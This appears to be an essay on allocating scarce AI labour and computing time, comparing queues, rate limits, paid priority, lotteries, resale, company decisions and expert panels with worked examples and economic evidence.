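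The order of service also affects whether people get the right kind of help. The economist Jacob Leshno studied this in *Dynamic Matching in Overloaded Waiting Lists*, where people choose between goods with different expected waits. Suppose one slot comes free each week, and it is equally likely to be on a large cluster for medical research or on one for engineering. A medical slot then comes up every two weeks on average. A medical researcher will wait up to six weeks for one, but would rather take an engineering slot than wait longer. With two people ahead, she expects a six-week wait and stays. With three ahead, she expects eight weeks and takes an engineering slot that an engineer could have used better. At other times the engineering line may happen to be the long one, and an engineer will take a medical slot.

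If the list never empties, every slot removes one person from it, so changing the order doesn't change the total wait, but it does change who gives up on the slot they wanted. If the operator picked at random among those waiting for medical slots, D, who is behind three others, would expect to wait five weeks instead of eight, or somewhat more if newcomers joined, and would probably stay. People at the front would wait longer, but they were unlikely to give up. Leshno shows that a simple random rule like this reduces such mismatches and leaves people better off overall.

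### Queues in AI services

AI companies mostly ration busy services with rate limits. A common design gives each account an allowance that refills steadily, for instance by 100,000 tokens a minute, up to a maximum. Each request uses some of the allowance, and when it runs out the server refuses further requests. The customer's software then pauses and tries again, usually doubling the pause after each refusal. If the whole service is overloaded and keeps no list of who came first, the next free place goes to the first request that arrives after it opens, so someone whose program tries every second has a better chance than someone who tries again an hour later.

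The cheaper batch services waste hardly anyone's time, because only people whose work can wait choose them. Selling priority has a less obvious effect. Kleinrock, in *Optimum Bribing for Queue Position*, worked out how long people wait when those who pay more go first. Suppose requests arrive at random, one server handles them without interrupting a job, and what people pay has nothing to do with how long their jobs take. Then the average wait of someone who pays *x* is

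$$W(x) = \frac{W_0}{\left(1-\rho+\rho B(x)\right)^2}$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the average time a newcomer waits for the job in progress to finish, ρ is the fraction of time the server is busy, and *B*(*x*) is the share of customers who pay less than *x*. If the server is busy 90 per cent of the time and *W*<sub>0</sub> is one minute, serving people in order of arrival makes everyone wait ten minutes on average. With paid priority the waits look like this:

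| Share of customers who pay less | Average wait |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100 minutes |
| 10% | 28 minutes |
| 25% | 9.5 minutes |
| 50% | 3.3 minutes |
| Nearly all | 1 minute |

About three-quarters of customers wait less than before, but those who pay least wait so much longer that the average across all customers is still ten minutes. A provider that sells priority also has little reason to shorten the ordinary queue, because customers won't pay to skip a short one.

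Lui (1985) notes that payments for a better place in a queue can signal how much people value a service, much as prices do. These payments also bring back the advantage of wealth. In the running example, there is never enough AI labour for everyone, so people at the back get nothing. If the four could bid for places, they would get the same division as in the market: 80, 10, 10 and 20 hours.

Social norms limit the buying and selling of places in ordinary queues. *A Market for Time* (2003) reports a field experiment in which strangers offered people in line up to $10 to let them cut in. Most people agreed, and higher offers made agreement more likely, but only a small minority took the money. With AI access, by contrast, a customer who buys a faster tier never sees the people who have to wait longer.

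### When software can wait

So far, spending 20 hours in line has been good evidence that someone badly needs help, because they could have spent that time on something else. That stops being true if a program can hold their place. Judging by Lyft's customers, fifteen minutes of a person's time is worth about $5. An agent could instead write a 5,000-token application for about 0.6 cents at the July 2026 price of GPT-5.6 Luna. A program could check every second whether a place has come free without using a language model.

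Once applying takes so little effort, whoever has the most software gets the most from the queue. Suppose the four start with the market's division of hours, their agents file claims in their spare moments, and the operator hands out next week's hours in proportion to the claims. A's agents file two-thirds of them, so A gets 80 hours again and D gets 20. The division stays the same every week, but A no longer pays for its hours.

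Claims could also use up much of the capacity they are competing for. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be the number of claims person *i* files, and let each claim take *k* agent-hours to prepare. If the operator still divides the 120 hours in proportion to claims, person *i* keeps

$$120\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j} - k\,c_i$$

hours for real work. This is a standard model of a contest. If *n* people each try to keep as many hours as possible, and none of them starts with an advantage, each spends

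$$k\,c_i = 120\,\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

agent-hours on claims. With four people that is 22.5 each. Everyone receives 30 hours and has 7.5 left, so three-quarters of all the AI labour goes into asking for AI labour, and the score drops to 16.1.

The agent time each claim takes, *k*, doesn't affect this loss. The four use up 90 hours whether a claim takes a minute and they file 5,400, or a second and they file 324,000. *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* found something similar in records of more than 73,000 homestead claims, many of which settlers won by getting to the land first. When racing became cheaper, people raced faster, which implies that racing still used up the gain. Real applicants may not compete as hard as the contest model assumes, but making applications quicker to file won't by itself reduce the total time spent on them.

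### The flood of papers at STOC

Academic conferences already receive applications that take little work to produce. They have a fixed number of talks and limited expert attention to allocate, and writing a paper used to take enough work to deter most people. For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, limited each author to five submissions. It had received about 800 in each of the previous two years and expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules (STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*). In early November 2026, its public list held 1,665 papers.

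The organisers introduced the rules because AI lets people write papers on important open problems without understanding them. The doubling fits that explanation, and it is hard to think of another cause that would act so fast. Two related conferences had grown by 50 and 66 per cent shortly before. Raffel reports in *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* that submissions to NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, doubled to around 40,000.

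Some of the growth in submissions may be good research. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that papers produced almost entirely by AI, and as good as those at major conferences, are becoming more frequent. STOC's reviewers also choose papers on merit, whereas a queue would accept whichever came first. The figures are therefore good evidence that applications multiply when they take little effort to make, but they don't show how many of the new ones had a weak claim to a place. A provider dividing AI labour would have to judge the strength of every request, and would probably use AI to do it.

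### Caps, deposits and waits for humans

A cap per person limits how much one applicant can submit, even with a thousand agents, but it does less to limit the number of applicants. At five papers each, 333 people could have written all 1,665 submissions to STOC. We can't know how many submissions there would have been without the cap, but it didn't keep the total near its old level.

A loose cap affects hardly anyone. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, now allows 20 papers per author, and fewer than 0.2 per cent of authors submitted more than that the year before. It has a stricter rule for newcomers, who may submit only one paper unless a co-author is qualified to review. Papers without such an author had about half the usual acceptance rate, but many were excellent, so the rule will also turn away good work. The organisers admit that it also gives qualified reviewers a reason to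 sell the use of their names on papers they didn't help write.

A tight cap on places per person makes a queue for AI labour work like a ration. If each person may hold one place and receives an equal share, the four get 30 hours each, and D can no longer get extra hours by waiting longer. The operator has to check that nobody registers twice.

Deposits make it expensive to file many claims without charging honest applicants much. The operator could take $10 for each claim and return it once the person has used the hours. Someone filing 1,000 claims would have to put up $10,000. But a person who earns $800 a week could cover 80 deposits with a week's income, while a person who earns $50 could cover only five. A deposit in AI credits would treat them alike, provided everyone had the same number of credits.

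Using the hours doesn't prove that anyone needed them, since an agent can always find something to do. A stricter operator would keep the deposits on frivolous claims, but would need a way to identify them. NeurIPS had a similar difficulty with its position paper track. It said that so many submissions seemed to break its rules on AI writing that it could no longer rely on authors' declarations. It began asking authors whose papers showed heavy AI involvement for evidence of how they had produced them.

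The remaining option is to require a wait or a task that only a human can complete. STOC requires a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author, visible on screen, explains the paper. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk, and the conference treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. For 1,665 papers, the talks would take 555 to 833 hours, not counting preparation. Unlike time spent in a petrol queue, this time isn't all wasted, because the videos can help reviewers understand the work. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the videos should also discourage people from generating papers with a few prompts, since faking a video would be prohibitively expensive "at least for now". The post also raises the concern that reviewers might judge authors by their English.

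A video works for STOC because the conference expects authors to understand their papers. D doesn't need to understand medicine to deserve a diagnosis, so requiring a human task in exchange for AI labour would mostly take up time. It could also be hardest on people with little spare time. If illness cuts D's spare time from 50 hours a week to 10, D gets 34 agent-hours from the queue, while B, who is healthy, gets 43.

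A could also pay people to wait. If A spends the usual $80 a week on stand-ins who charge $4 an hour, they wait 20 hours for A, as long as D waits in person when D has 50 spare hours. A and D then get 49 agent-hours each, and the score falls from 27.5 to 26.5. To prevent this, the operator would have to make people wait in person and check their identities, and the four would still lose 30 hours a week between them.

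## Lotteries

The operator of the counter could save the four people their 30 hours of waiting by drawing names instead. Entering a lottery takes almost no time, and neither money nor free time improves anyone's chances. In the simplest lottery, everyone has the same chance. A weighted lottery gives some people a better chance, for instance because they need the prize more. The operator also has to decide whether winners may sell what they win.

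### Projects that need 60 hours

In the running example, even a few agent-hours do some good, but some work is worth nothing until it is finished. Suppose each of the four people has a project that needs 60 agent-hours this week and is useless with fewer. With rations of 30 hours, nobody finishes. If the operator instead draws two names and gives each winner 60 hours, two people finish, and each of the four has a 50% chance of winning.

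If *v*(*h*) is the value a person gets from *h* hours, the draw is better than equal shares when

$$\tfrac{1}{2}v(60) + \tfrac{1}{2}v(0) > v(30)$$

For the 60-hour project, with a value of 1 when finished, the left side is one half and the right side is zero. When people can split the work and each extra hour adds less than the one before, the right side is larger. If everyone keeps 10 hours and the operator raffles the other 80 in two blocks of 40, winners have 50 hours and losers have 10. The expected score is then 24.9, compared with 27.2 for equal rations of 30 hours. An even chance of 50 or 10 hours is worth only as much to each person as 22 hours for certain.

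Entry to a lottery can be voluntary. Suppose four people, A, B, C and D, have equal claims to 120 hours of AI labour. B and C have small tasks, while A and D each have a project that needs 60 hours. B and C could take 30 hours each, and A and D could draw for the remaining 60. Each person would get 30 hours on average, but only A and D, who benefit from gambling, would take the risk.

Many projects can also wait a week. If each person gets 30 hours a week and work carries over, all four projects finish at the end of the second week. If people take turns instead, two projects finish at the end of the first week and two at the end of the second, so two people finish sooner and nobody finishes later. The lottery then only decides who goes first. It matters much more when a project can't wait, or when there are far more projects than the operator could ever complete.

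### Equal claims and unequal needs

The philosopher John Broome gave the best-known account of why a lottery can be fair. In *Selecting people randomly* (1984), he argued that a utilitarian approach, which looks only at the total good done, doesn't adequately explain why. In his own theory, as Piller sets it out in *Treating Broome Fairly*, fairness means satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and a person has a claim to something when others owe it to them.

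Suppose A and D have equal claims to a single 60-hour block. Giving it to neither would be perfectly fair, since both would get the same, but it would waste the block. Handing it to A would give D neither the block nor a chance of getting it. A draw would also leave one of them without the block, but it would give both the same chance. On Broome's theory, a draw is therefore fairer than choosing a recipient directly, less fair than withholding the block, and right only when the good the block does outweighs the remaining unfairness.

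For positional uses, where one person gains at another's expense, letting the block go to waste may be fair and the best choice. If A and D want it for a lawsuit against each other, a lottery could decide the case by luck. Piller gives the similar example of two rival firms that would each rather neither got a public resource than risk the other getting it.

Equal chances ignore differences in need. When the operator draws two of the four names, D loses half the time, despite having four times A's need weight. A weighted lottery is the natural reply. Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents’ Claims*, writes Broome's rule for a single indivisible good as

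$$\text{chance of person } i = \frac{S_i}{\sum_j S_j}$$

where *S<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of person *i*'s claim. If need weights measure the strength of claims, the chances are one in eight for A and for B, one in four for C and one in two for D. With two blocks the chances double, so D is certain to get one, and the other three draw for the second. If finishing a project is worth the person's need weight, the equal draw achieves 4 on average and the weighted draw 5.5. Simply giving the blocks to C and D achieves 6.

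Philosophers disagree about whether to hold a lottery when the operator knows who needs the blocks most. Brad Hooker, to whom Piller is responding, imagines a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. Hooker thinks a lottery would take a risk for no good reason, even if the first person had 999 chances in 1,000. Piller agrees about such lopsided cases, and argues that Broome's theory can accommodate them because letting a much weaker claim win is itself very unfair. But when the claims are nearly equal, say 51 to 49, Piller thinks it is worse to leave one person with no chance than to risk the weaker claim winning. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, disagrees even about these cases, and holds that a fair outcome always takes priority over any fairness that a lottery adds.

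Lazenby's position is harder to apply because nobody can measure need precisely. Critics of weighted lotteries object that nobody can calculate how much more an arm should count than a finger. Sharadin replies that a weighted lottery requires only the relative strength of claims, and that dividing a good in proportion to claims requires the same information. An operator allocating AI labour can probably do no better than group people roughly by need. It could serve urgent medical cases first and draw lots among people whose needs it can't tell apart.

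When projects would help overlapping groups, a lottery cannot always give everyone an equal chance of benefiting. If one research campaign would help A and B and another would help B and C, B gains whichever the operator chooses. *Weighing Up Weighted Lotteries* (2020) argues that overlapping groups like these require a weighted lottery.

### Car licences in Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing and Shanghai both limit the number of new cars, but for years Beijing allocated licences by lottery and Shanghai by auction. From January 2011 Beijing gave out about 20,000 a month. Winners couldn't transfer their licences, and anyone who let one expire couldn't enter the lottery again for three years. By the end of 2013 the chance of winning had fallen from one in ten to one in a hundred. Shanghai auctioned about 10,000 licences a month online, and by March 2013 the average bid was over 92,000 yuan, more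 than the price of many entry-level cars.

In *Better Lucky Than Rich?*, Li (2018) estimates that Beijing's lottery caused a welfare loss of 30 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, in 2012. An auction at a single price would have raised nearly 20 billion yuan, more than the city spent on public transport subsidies.

A lottery doesn't show what people would pay, so Li inferred it from car sales in Beijing, Shanghai and two nearby cities without limits. In Li's 2014 draft, the model predicted that a single-price auction in Shanghai would clear at 53,020 yuan, close to the lowest winning bid of 52,800 in the real auction. The match is reassuring because Li hadn't fitted the model to the bids. A later survey, *The Welfare Cost of Beijing’s Lottery Policy*, estimated the gain from switching Beijing to an auction at about 20 billion yuan.

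Part of the loss came from people entering too soon. Liu, Li and Shen found that Beijing households joined the lottery at least four years earlier, on average, than they would have bought a car without the limit, and attribute more than half of the total loss to these timing effects. When the odds are poor, it makes sense to enter long before you need the prize, which makes the odds worse for people who need it now. A lottery for AI labour would have the same problem, especially if people's agents entered every draw for them.

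These estimates measure value by what people would pay, which again mixes need with wealth. In 2012 the richest 4 per cent of Beijing's households bought more than 20 per cent of its new cars. Some of the 30 billion yuan is therefore a loss only if an extra yuan matters as much to a rich family as to a poor one. The revenue is a better argument for an auction, because the city could spend it on people who don't own cars. However, in a 2013 survey of 800 residents, nearly 70 per cent wanted to improve the lottery, but only 7.7 per cent of those wanted to replace it with an auction, while 41.5 per cent wanted a mixture of the two.

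Harm to others can also change which method is better. People who would pay more for a licence tend to drive further and in less fuel-efficient cars, so an auction leads to more traffic and pollution than a lottery for the same number of licences. In Li's draft, the lottery's lower harm offset only about a sixth of what it lost by giving licences to people who valued them less. But if each extra yuan that someone would pay came with more than a yuan of extra harm, the auction would give licences to the people whose driving had the smallest benefit net of harm.

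A lottery could allocate AI labour better than an auction when the highest bidder's use harms someone else. Suppose A would pay $80 for a block of AI labour to use in a lawsuit that costs D $90, while D would pay $20 to use the same block for a diagnosis. An auction gives A the block, for a net loss of $10. The diagnosis would produce a gain of $20, so an even draw produces an average gain of $5. Banning the block's use for the lawsuit would be better than either, but an operator may not be able to tell from a request which uses are harmful.

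### What happened to Georgia's land

In the early 19th century the American state of Georgia gave white settlers almost three-quarters of its land in eight lotteries, after expelling the Creek and Cherokee people who lived there. Land companies had bribed a majority of the legislature in the 1790s, and politicians wanted a method that was hard to corrupt. Surveyors divided each area into equal parcels. Officials then drew names from one barrel and parcels from another, with blank slips for the losers.

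Winners could sell at once without ever seeing their land, and whole parcels traded fairly easily. But surveyors had used parcels of 490 acres in some places and 250 or fewer in others, and Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, found that for 50 to 80 years differences in farm size matched these differences almost one for one. The effect disappeared only after 150 years. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the unsuitable sizes made land in the lottery area worth about 20 per cent less in 1880.

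The Coase theorem holds that if trading costs nothing, it doesn't matter for efficiency who owns something first, because people will trade until it reaches whoever can use it best. In Georgia, trading one parcel was easy, but making a larger farm meant buying from neighbours, each of whom had to agree. The 150 years are therefore the time it took to correct the size of the parcels, and aren't evidence that winners who couldn't farm their land kept it that long.

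Agent-hours should be much easier to recombine than land. A buyer can get 30 hours from each of two strangers, and the operator can change the size of the blocks every week. I expect trade would correct a bad first division within weeks, although I am inferring this from how the two goods differ. Work that needs thousands of connected chips in one data centre at once would be an exception. If different people had won long leases on those chips, a buyer would have to persuade all of them, much as a Georgia farmer had to persuade the neighbours.

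The lotteries also show how a windfall affected families. Nearly every eligible man took part (Bleakley and Ferrie, *Up from Poverty?*, 2012), so winners and losers differed mainly in luck. The same authors' *Shocking Behavior* (2013) reports that winners gained close to the median level of wealth and had slightly more children, but didn't send them to school more. Their sons grew up no richer or more literate than losers' sons, and their grandchildren did no better at school.

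This is a reason not to expect one large prize to make a family permanently richer, but it is little evidence about whether a prize can solve a particular problem. If D wins 60 hours and uses them to find the right treatment, the draw has succeeded even if D's grandchildren are no richer.

### When winners may sell

The United States assigned some radio frequencies by lottery between 1981 and 1993, according to Budish, Che and colleagues (2013). The Federal Communications Commission received nearly 400,000 applications for mobile phone licences, the most valuable prizes. Many came from speculators who did not intend to run a phone network. In 1989 one group won the licence for Cape Cod, Massachusetts, and sold it to a phone company for $41 million. The licences did reach companies that could use them, but the speculators kept money that the public could have had. The commission switched to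 auctions in 1994, and the first auction raised ten times what Congress's budget office had predicted.

But resale can also make a lottery better than a market. Che, Gale and Kim (2013), in *Assigning Resources to Budget-Constrained Agents*, show that when some buyers are short of money, a random draw with resale can allocate a good to people who value it more than those who would get it in a competitive market. Some people who value the good highly but couldn't afford it in the market win the draw and keep it, while winners who value it less sell to people who can pay.

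Suppose 400 people want 200 blocks of AI labour. Half are rich, and the other half are poor, with only $50 each. In each half, 100 people have an urgent project worth $400 to them, meaning they would pay that much if they had it, and 100 have a minor project worth $100. In a market, the price settles between $50 and $100, and the rich buy every block.

| Rule | Urgent projects, rich | Urgent projects, poor | Minor projects |
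| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Draw without resale | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Draw with resale | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Draw with resale and 400 speculators | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| Blocks go to the poor first, with resale | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Without resale, the lottery serves different people from the market but does not serve a larger number of urgent projects. With resale, the 50 rich people who have urgent projects but lost the draw buy access from winners with minor projects, which raises the number of urgent projects served from 100 to 150.

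Speculators reduce this gain because they win blocks that poor people with urgent projects might have won and kept. As more speculators enter, the allocation approaches the one a market would produce, except that the speculators collect the money. Che and Gale (2006) likewise find in *Market versus Non-Market Assignment of Initial Ownership* that resale is critical to a lottery's advantage but attracts speculation that undermines it.

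If an operator knows people's wealth and lets them resell access, giving priority to the poorest is more efficient than a random draw, as Kim and Lee show in *Assigning Property Rights to Scarce Resources when Individual Wealth Levels are Observable*. In the example, this serves all 200 urgent projects, because the poor people with minor projects sell their access to the rich people with urgent ones.

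If the operator can't observe wealth, the best scheme that Che and colleagues found combines a draw at a discounted price with a cash payment that discourages people from claiming something they hardly value. In the example with 400 people, the operator could charge $50 for a block and pay slightly more than $50 to anyone who doesn't claim one. Someone with a minor project would gain only $50 from buying a block, so they would take the cash. The 200 people with urgent projects would claim the 200 blocks, so this example needs no draw, and the sales would cover nearly all of the payments to the other 200.

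### A draw for a research campaign

None of this evidence comes from AI labour, so applying it to a research campaign that needs a whole cluster for a month requires several inferences. The arithmetic of the 60-hour project applies only if splitting the cluster would ruin the work. Many campaigns could run on half the chips for two months, and their organisers would have a reason to exaggerate how much they need at once. The operator could test such claims by offering everyone a choice between a guaranteed small share and a chance at a large one, with the same expected amount either way.

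Whether to allow resale depends on why people can't pay. A biotech start-up with a promising drug can often borrow or find investors, so it could buy in an ordinary market. D can't borrow against a diagnosis, so only D's case resembles the theory of Che and colleagues. For people like D, a draw with resale might work well if the operator limited entry to one per person and kept out companies that only wanted to resell. The prizes should also last only a month or so, because poor winners might sell a permanent right cheaply, as many Russians did with their vouchers.

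A draw among applicants also gives a project that might cure thousands of people the same chance as one that would help only its organiser. Weighting the draw by the organiser's own need doesn't solve this, since most of the first project's benefit would go to others. The lottery's operator would have to ask those people what they want, for instance by a vote, or have someone judge the projects before the draw.

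## Allocation by companies and expert panels

Company managers and expert panels already assign a good deal of AI labour by judging whose work matters more, without a lottery. Managers at an AI company decide how many chips go to training, research, paying customers and free users, and who may use the strongest models. They rely on revenue forecasts, research plans and safety tests, and everyone else sees these decisions as prices, usage limits and lists of approved customers. An expert panel scores written proposals, and the winners get an allotment of machine-hours to use by a fixed date.

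### What companies keep and what they give away

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on answering users' requests. Most of the $5 billion went to experiments, and much less went to the final training of released models.

A split between training and answering requests doesn't show how much AI labour a company keeps for itself, because a model that writes code for the company's own engineers is also answering requests. This internal use had become substantial by August 2026. OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 a year. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was using Mythos 5 and Model 2, which it had no plans to release, "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating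 data.

Suppose the company in the running example keeps 60 of its 120 agent-hours for its own research and sells the rest. The price doubles to $2, everyone's hours halve, and the score falls from 23.3 to 17.7. The company still takes in $120, so it loses no revenue by doing the research, although a company with rivals would lose customers. If the research doubles what an agent can do in an hour, the four people get as much work from their agents as they did originally, and twice as much once the company sells all 120 hours again. The research may well be a good investment on their behalf, but they have no say in it.

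Companies also give capacity to people they choose. In August 2026 Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 one-year subscriptions. Standard ones were free, and ones with five times the usage limit cost $15 a month (Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026)). Under Anthropic's *Team plan for scientists terms*, principal investigators or their equivalents at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes can apply. Eligibility is easy to check, but the rule excludes capable amateurs. A separate programme gives credits to research that the company considers high-impact. By October it had 20 partner foundations, institutions and research groups (Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026)).

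### Models that require approval

Some AI labour isn't for sale to everyone who can pay. Anthropic's Mythos models are good at finding flaws in software, which helps both those who want to fix the flaws and those who want to exploit them. The company therefore initially limited access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, under Project Glasswing. In June 2026 it added 150 more, among them power, water and healthcare companies (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026)). It planned to add further infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers next, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

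A week after that expansion, the company released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against misuse. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. Most customers were therefore excluded from that generation of models only temporarily.

Governments can overrule a company's list. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the United States blocked foreign users from both models. Anthropic could not immediately check who its users were, so it withdrew the models altogether (Techzine, *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*). Later that month, it got the government's permission to restore Mythos to selected organisations (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*).

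By November there were two versions of one underlying model. Anyone on a paid plan can use Fable 5.2, but its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models. Approved security and life-sciences organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which lacks those safeguards. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, an entry in a software directory, lists the same price for both and says that organisations doing general software work cannot get access to Mythos. OpenAI took a similar approach in September, when it said it would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)).

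Companies could next decide not to release their strongest models to anyone. Mills (2026) reported in November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees no longer believe the two companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report drew on more than two dozen sources. Some people in the debate want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training them. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if that hurts the company.

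Internal-only models would make managers' decisions much more important. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Everyone can read the proof, but only the company could choose to use the model on that problem instead of, say, D's illness. D could not get access by paying, waiting or winning a draw. Mills reports the idea of offering outsiders products built on such models for science, mathematics and business, which would give them some of the benefit while the company kept control of the model.

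### Why the first allocation matters

Litowitz and colleagues describe current access to AI as allocation by platform "fiat", since a handful of companies set the price tiers, rate limits and rules of use. They argue that the first allocation affects efficiency as well as fairness. Bargaining over AI access involves high transaction costs, so the Coase theorem doesn't apply and a poor first allocation can last.

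They don't measure these costs, which look small for ordinary agent-hours. The argument is much stronger for restricted models. A hospital approved to use Mythos can't pass its access to a researcher with a better use for it, because approval exists to prevent such transfers.

The case for public allocation is also strong for public goods. Litowitz and colleagues compare a question about how bacteria resist antibiotics with one about getting more people to click on advertisements. Answering the first could help millions of people, but the researcher has no practical way to collect a little money from each of them in advance, and so can't outbid the advertiser. Buyers also can't tell what an answer is worth until they have it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962. This favours routine commercial work, whose value is known beforehand, over research that might produce nothing.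 Litowitz and colleagues conclude that competition can handle most sales of tokens, but that some public allocation is probably necessary for questions like the one about antibiotics.

### An application for machine time

Governments already allocate computing to researchers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's NAIRR pilot combines public machines with donations from companies, and the Department of Energy's INCITE programme gives access to its supercomputers. The European Union's EuroHPC has a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027 and charges researchers nothing. Companies can apply too if they promise to publish their results. Nagar and Eaves (2025) calculate in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that NAIRR's computing power equals about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which they consider too little for America's researchers, let alone anyone else.

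In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied how Britain does this. They interviewed people at seven organisations that run or fund research computing, and surveyed ten other people, most of whom manage machines or support their users. The survey is too small to represent researchers, but the interviews show in some detail what happens to an application.

A cosmologist who wants time on DiRAC, a computing service for theoretical physics, astronomy and cosmology, waits for a call for proposals, then describes her research and the machine-hours it needs. Reviewers judge the science and the computing request independently, so she can fail on either. DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round, and she gets her answer months after the call. If she succeeds, she receives credits for processor-hours, and any she hasn't used by the end of the quarter expire. DiRAC reviews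 small awards if their holders use less than 50 per cent of them, and large awards if they use less than 80 per cent. It also considers past use when setting priority.

The credits don't start her program. She submits it to a queue, where software typically ranks the waiting jobs by a weighted sum:

$$\text{priority} = w_1\,\text{age} + w_2\,\text{fair share} + w_3\,\text{service class} + w_4\,\text{size} + \dots$$

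Age is how long the job has waited, and the fair-share term falls as a user's recent use rises. Administrators choose the weights, so they make a second allocation decision after the panel's. In one simulation by Zachariadis and colleagues, changing the weights cut the average slowdown (the time from submission to completion, divided by running time) from 13.3 to 8.2, while the share of the machine in use fell by less than one percentage point.

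The cosmologist must also state in advance how long her job will run. The system stops any job that exceeds its stated time, so users regularly overstate, even though longer requests are harder to fit in and may start later. Most services charge for the time people reserve, even if the machine does nothing useful in it. The quarterly deadline also encourages waste, as expiry dates do with other credits.

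### What judgement can add

A panel that correctly estimated the four people's needs in the running example could give them the best division without taxes or cash transfers. It could also refuse A's request for help with a lawsuit against D, or give extra hours to a project that might cure thousands of people. Prices and equal shares can't make these distinctions, because they don't depend on what the hours are for.

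Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a computing service handling 500 jobs, each with a deadline and an invented scientific value. A benchmark schedule with full information about the jobs, including their value, finished all 500 on time and preserved all 2,388 units of value. First come, first served and two variants of it finished about 340 and preserved only about two-thirds of the value, even though their jobs waited about half as long on average. The researchers see this as a reason to test ranking jobs by value.

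The result supports judgement less strongly than it seems to. One of the two variants gave priority according to value, and it finished 339 jobs on time, compared with 341 for plain first come, first served. Most of the benchmark's advantage therefore probably came from knowing in advance which jobs would arrive and how long they would take, and a panel doesn't have that information.

Pooling capacity may help more than careful ranking. In another simulation, one cluster was busy and a second was mostly idle. Sending each job to whichever cluster looked likely to finish it first cut the average wait from 128 minutes to 4. Zachariadis and colleagues worry that the extra work could harm local users of the cluster that receives it, though their simulations don't measure this.

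### What judgement costs

Operators told Zachariadis and colleagues that allocation reviews take some 60 to 100 person-hours, and the project concluded that manual review limits the system's growth more than hardware does. Applicants usually spend far more time than reviewers. A study of Australia's main medical research funder estimated that scientists spent 550 working years preparing 3,727 proposals in 2012, or about 34 working days each, and roughly four in five proposals failed. Some of that work may have improved the research, but most of it seems to have been wasted, like time spent queuing for petrol.

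Panels also make mistakes, and the running example shows how many they can afford.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Panel that judges need correctly | 15 | 15 | 30 | 60 | 28.6 |
| Panel that confuses A with D | 60 | 15 | 30 | 15 | 24.4 |
| Equal ration | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 27.2 |
| Market | 80 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 23.3 |

If the panel confuses A with D more than a third of the time, it does worse on average than giving everyone 30 hours. Most panels should manage to avoid confusing mild curiosity with a serious illness, but they do much worse with close cases. In 2018 Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to America's National Institutes of Health, and found practically no agreement among people scoring the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good proposals with one another.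 This suggests using panels to sort applications roughly and drawing lots among those they can't separate, as the British Academy has done with small research grants since 2022.

Reputation sways reviewers too. In an experiment published in 2022, Jürgen Huber and colleagues asked hundreds of researchers to review the same finance paper, written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23 per cent recommended rejection, compared with 48 per cent of those who saw no name and 65 per cent of those who saw only the colleague's. Hiding names would help, but a request for machine time often depends on the applicant's record, and specialists can guess who wrote the request.

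Some people never reach the review stage. Zachariadis and colleagues found that barriers are highest for early-career researchers without an established supervisor or local technical support, and for people in biology, medicine and the social sciences who are new to large computers. They recommend a quick route for small or exploratory requests, with checks on how people use the time instead of a full review beforehand. They estimate this would cost about £30,000 a year to run. In the running example, if everyone got 15 hours without an application, only C and D would have a good case for more.

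When officials hand out something valuable, people spend money trying to influence them. The economist Anne Krueger described this in 1974, using import licences in India and Turkey. Where officials gave out licences in proportion to factory capacity, firms had a reason to build capacity they didn't need. Krueger valued Turkey's licences in 1968 at about 15 per cent of national output. Because this figure is the value of the licences, it is closer to an upper limit on what firms wasted pursuing them than a measurement of that waste. Awarding compute based on past use would create the same incentive, since a laboratory could qualify for more by running useless jobs.

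Those who allocate access to AI gain power over those who must apply for it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as a new centre of power in cybersecurity because they help choose which defenders get the best tools. A security firm that depends on an AI company's approval might hesitate to criticise that company. A public panel can also abuse its position, but it can publish its criteria and hear appeals without revealing commercial secrets of its own.

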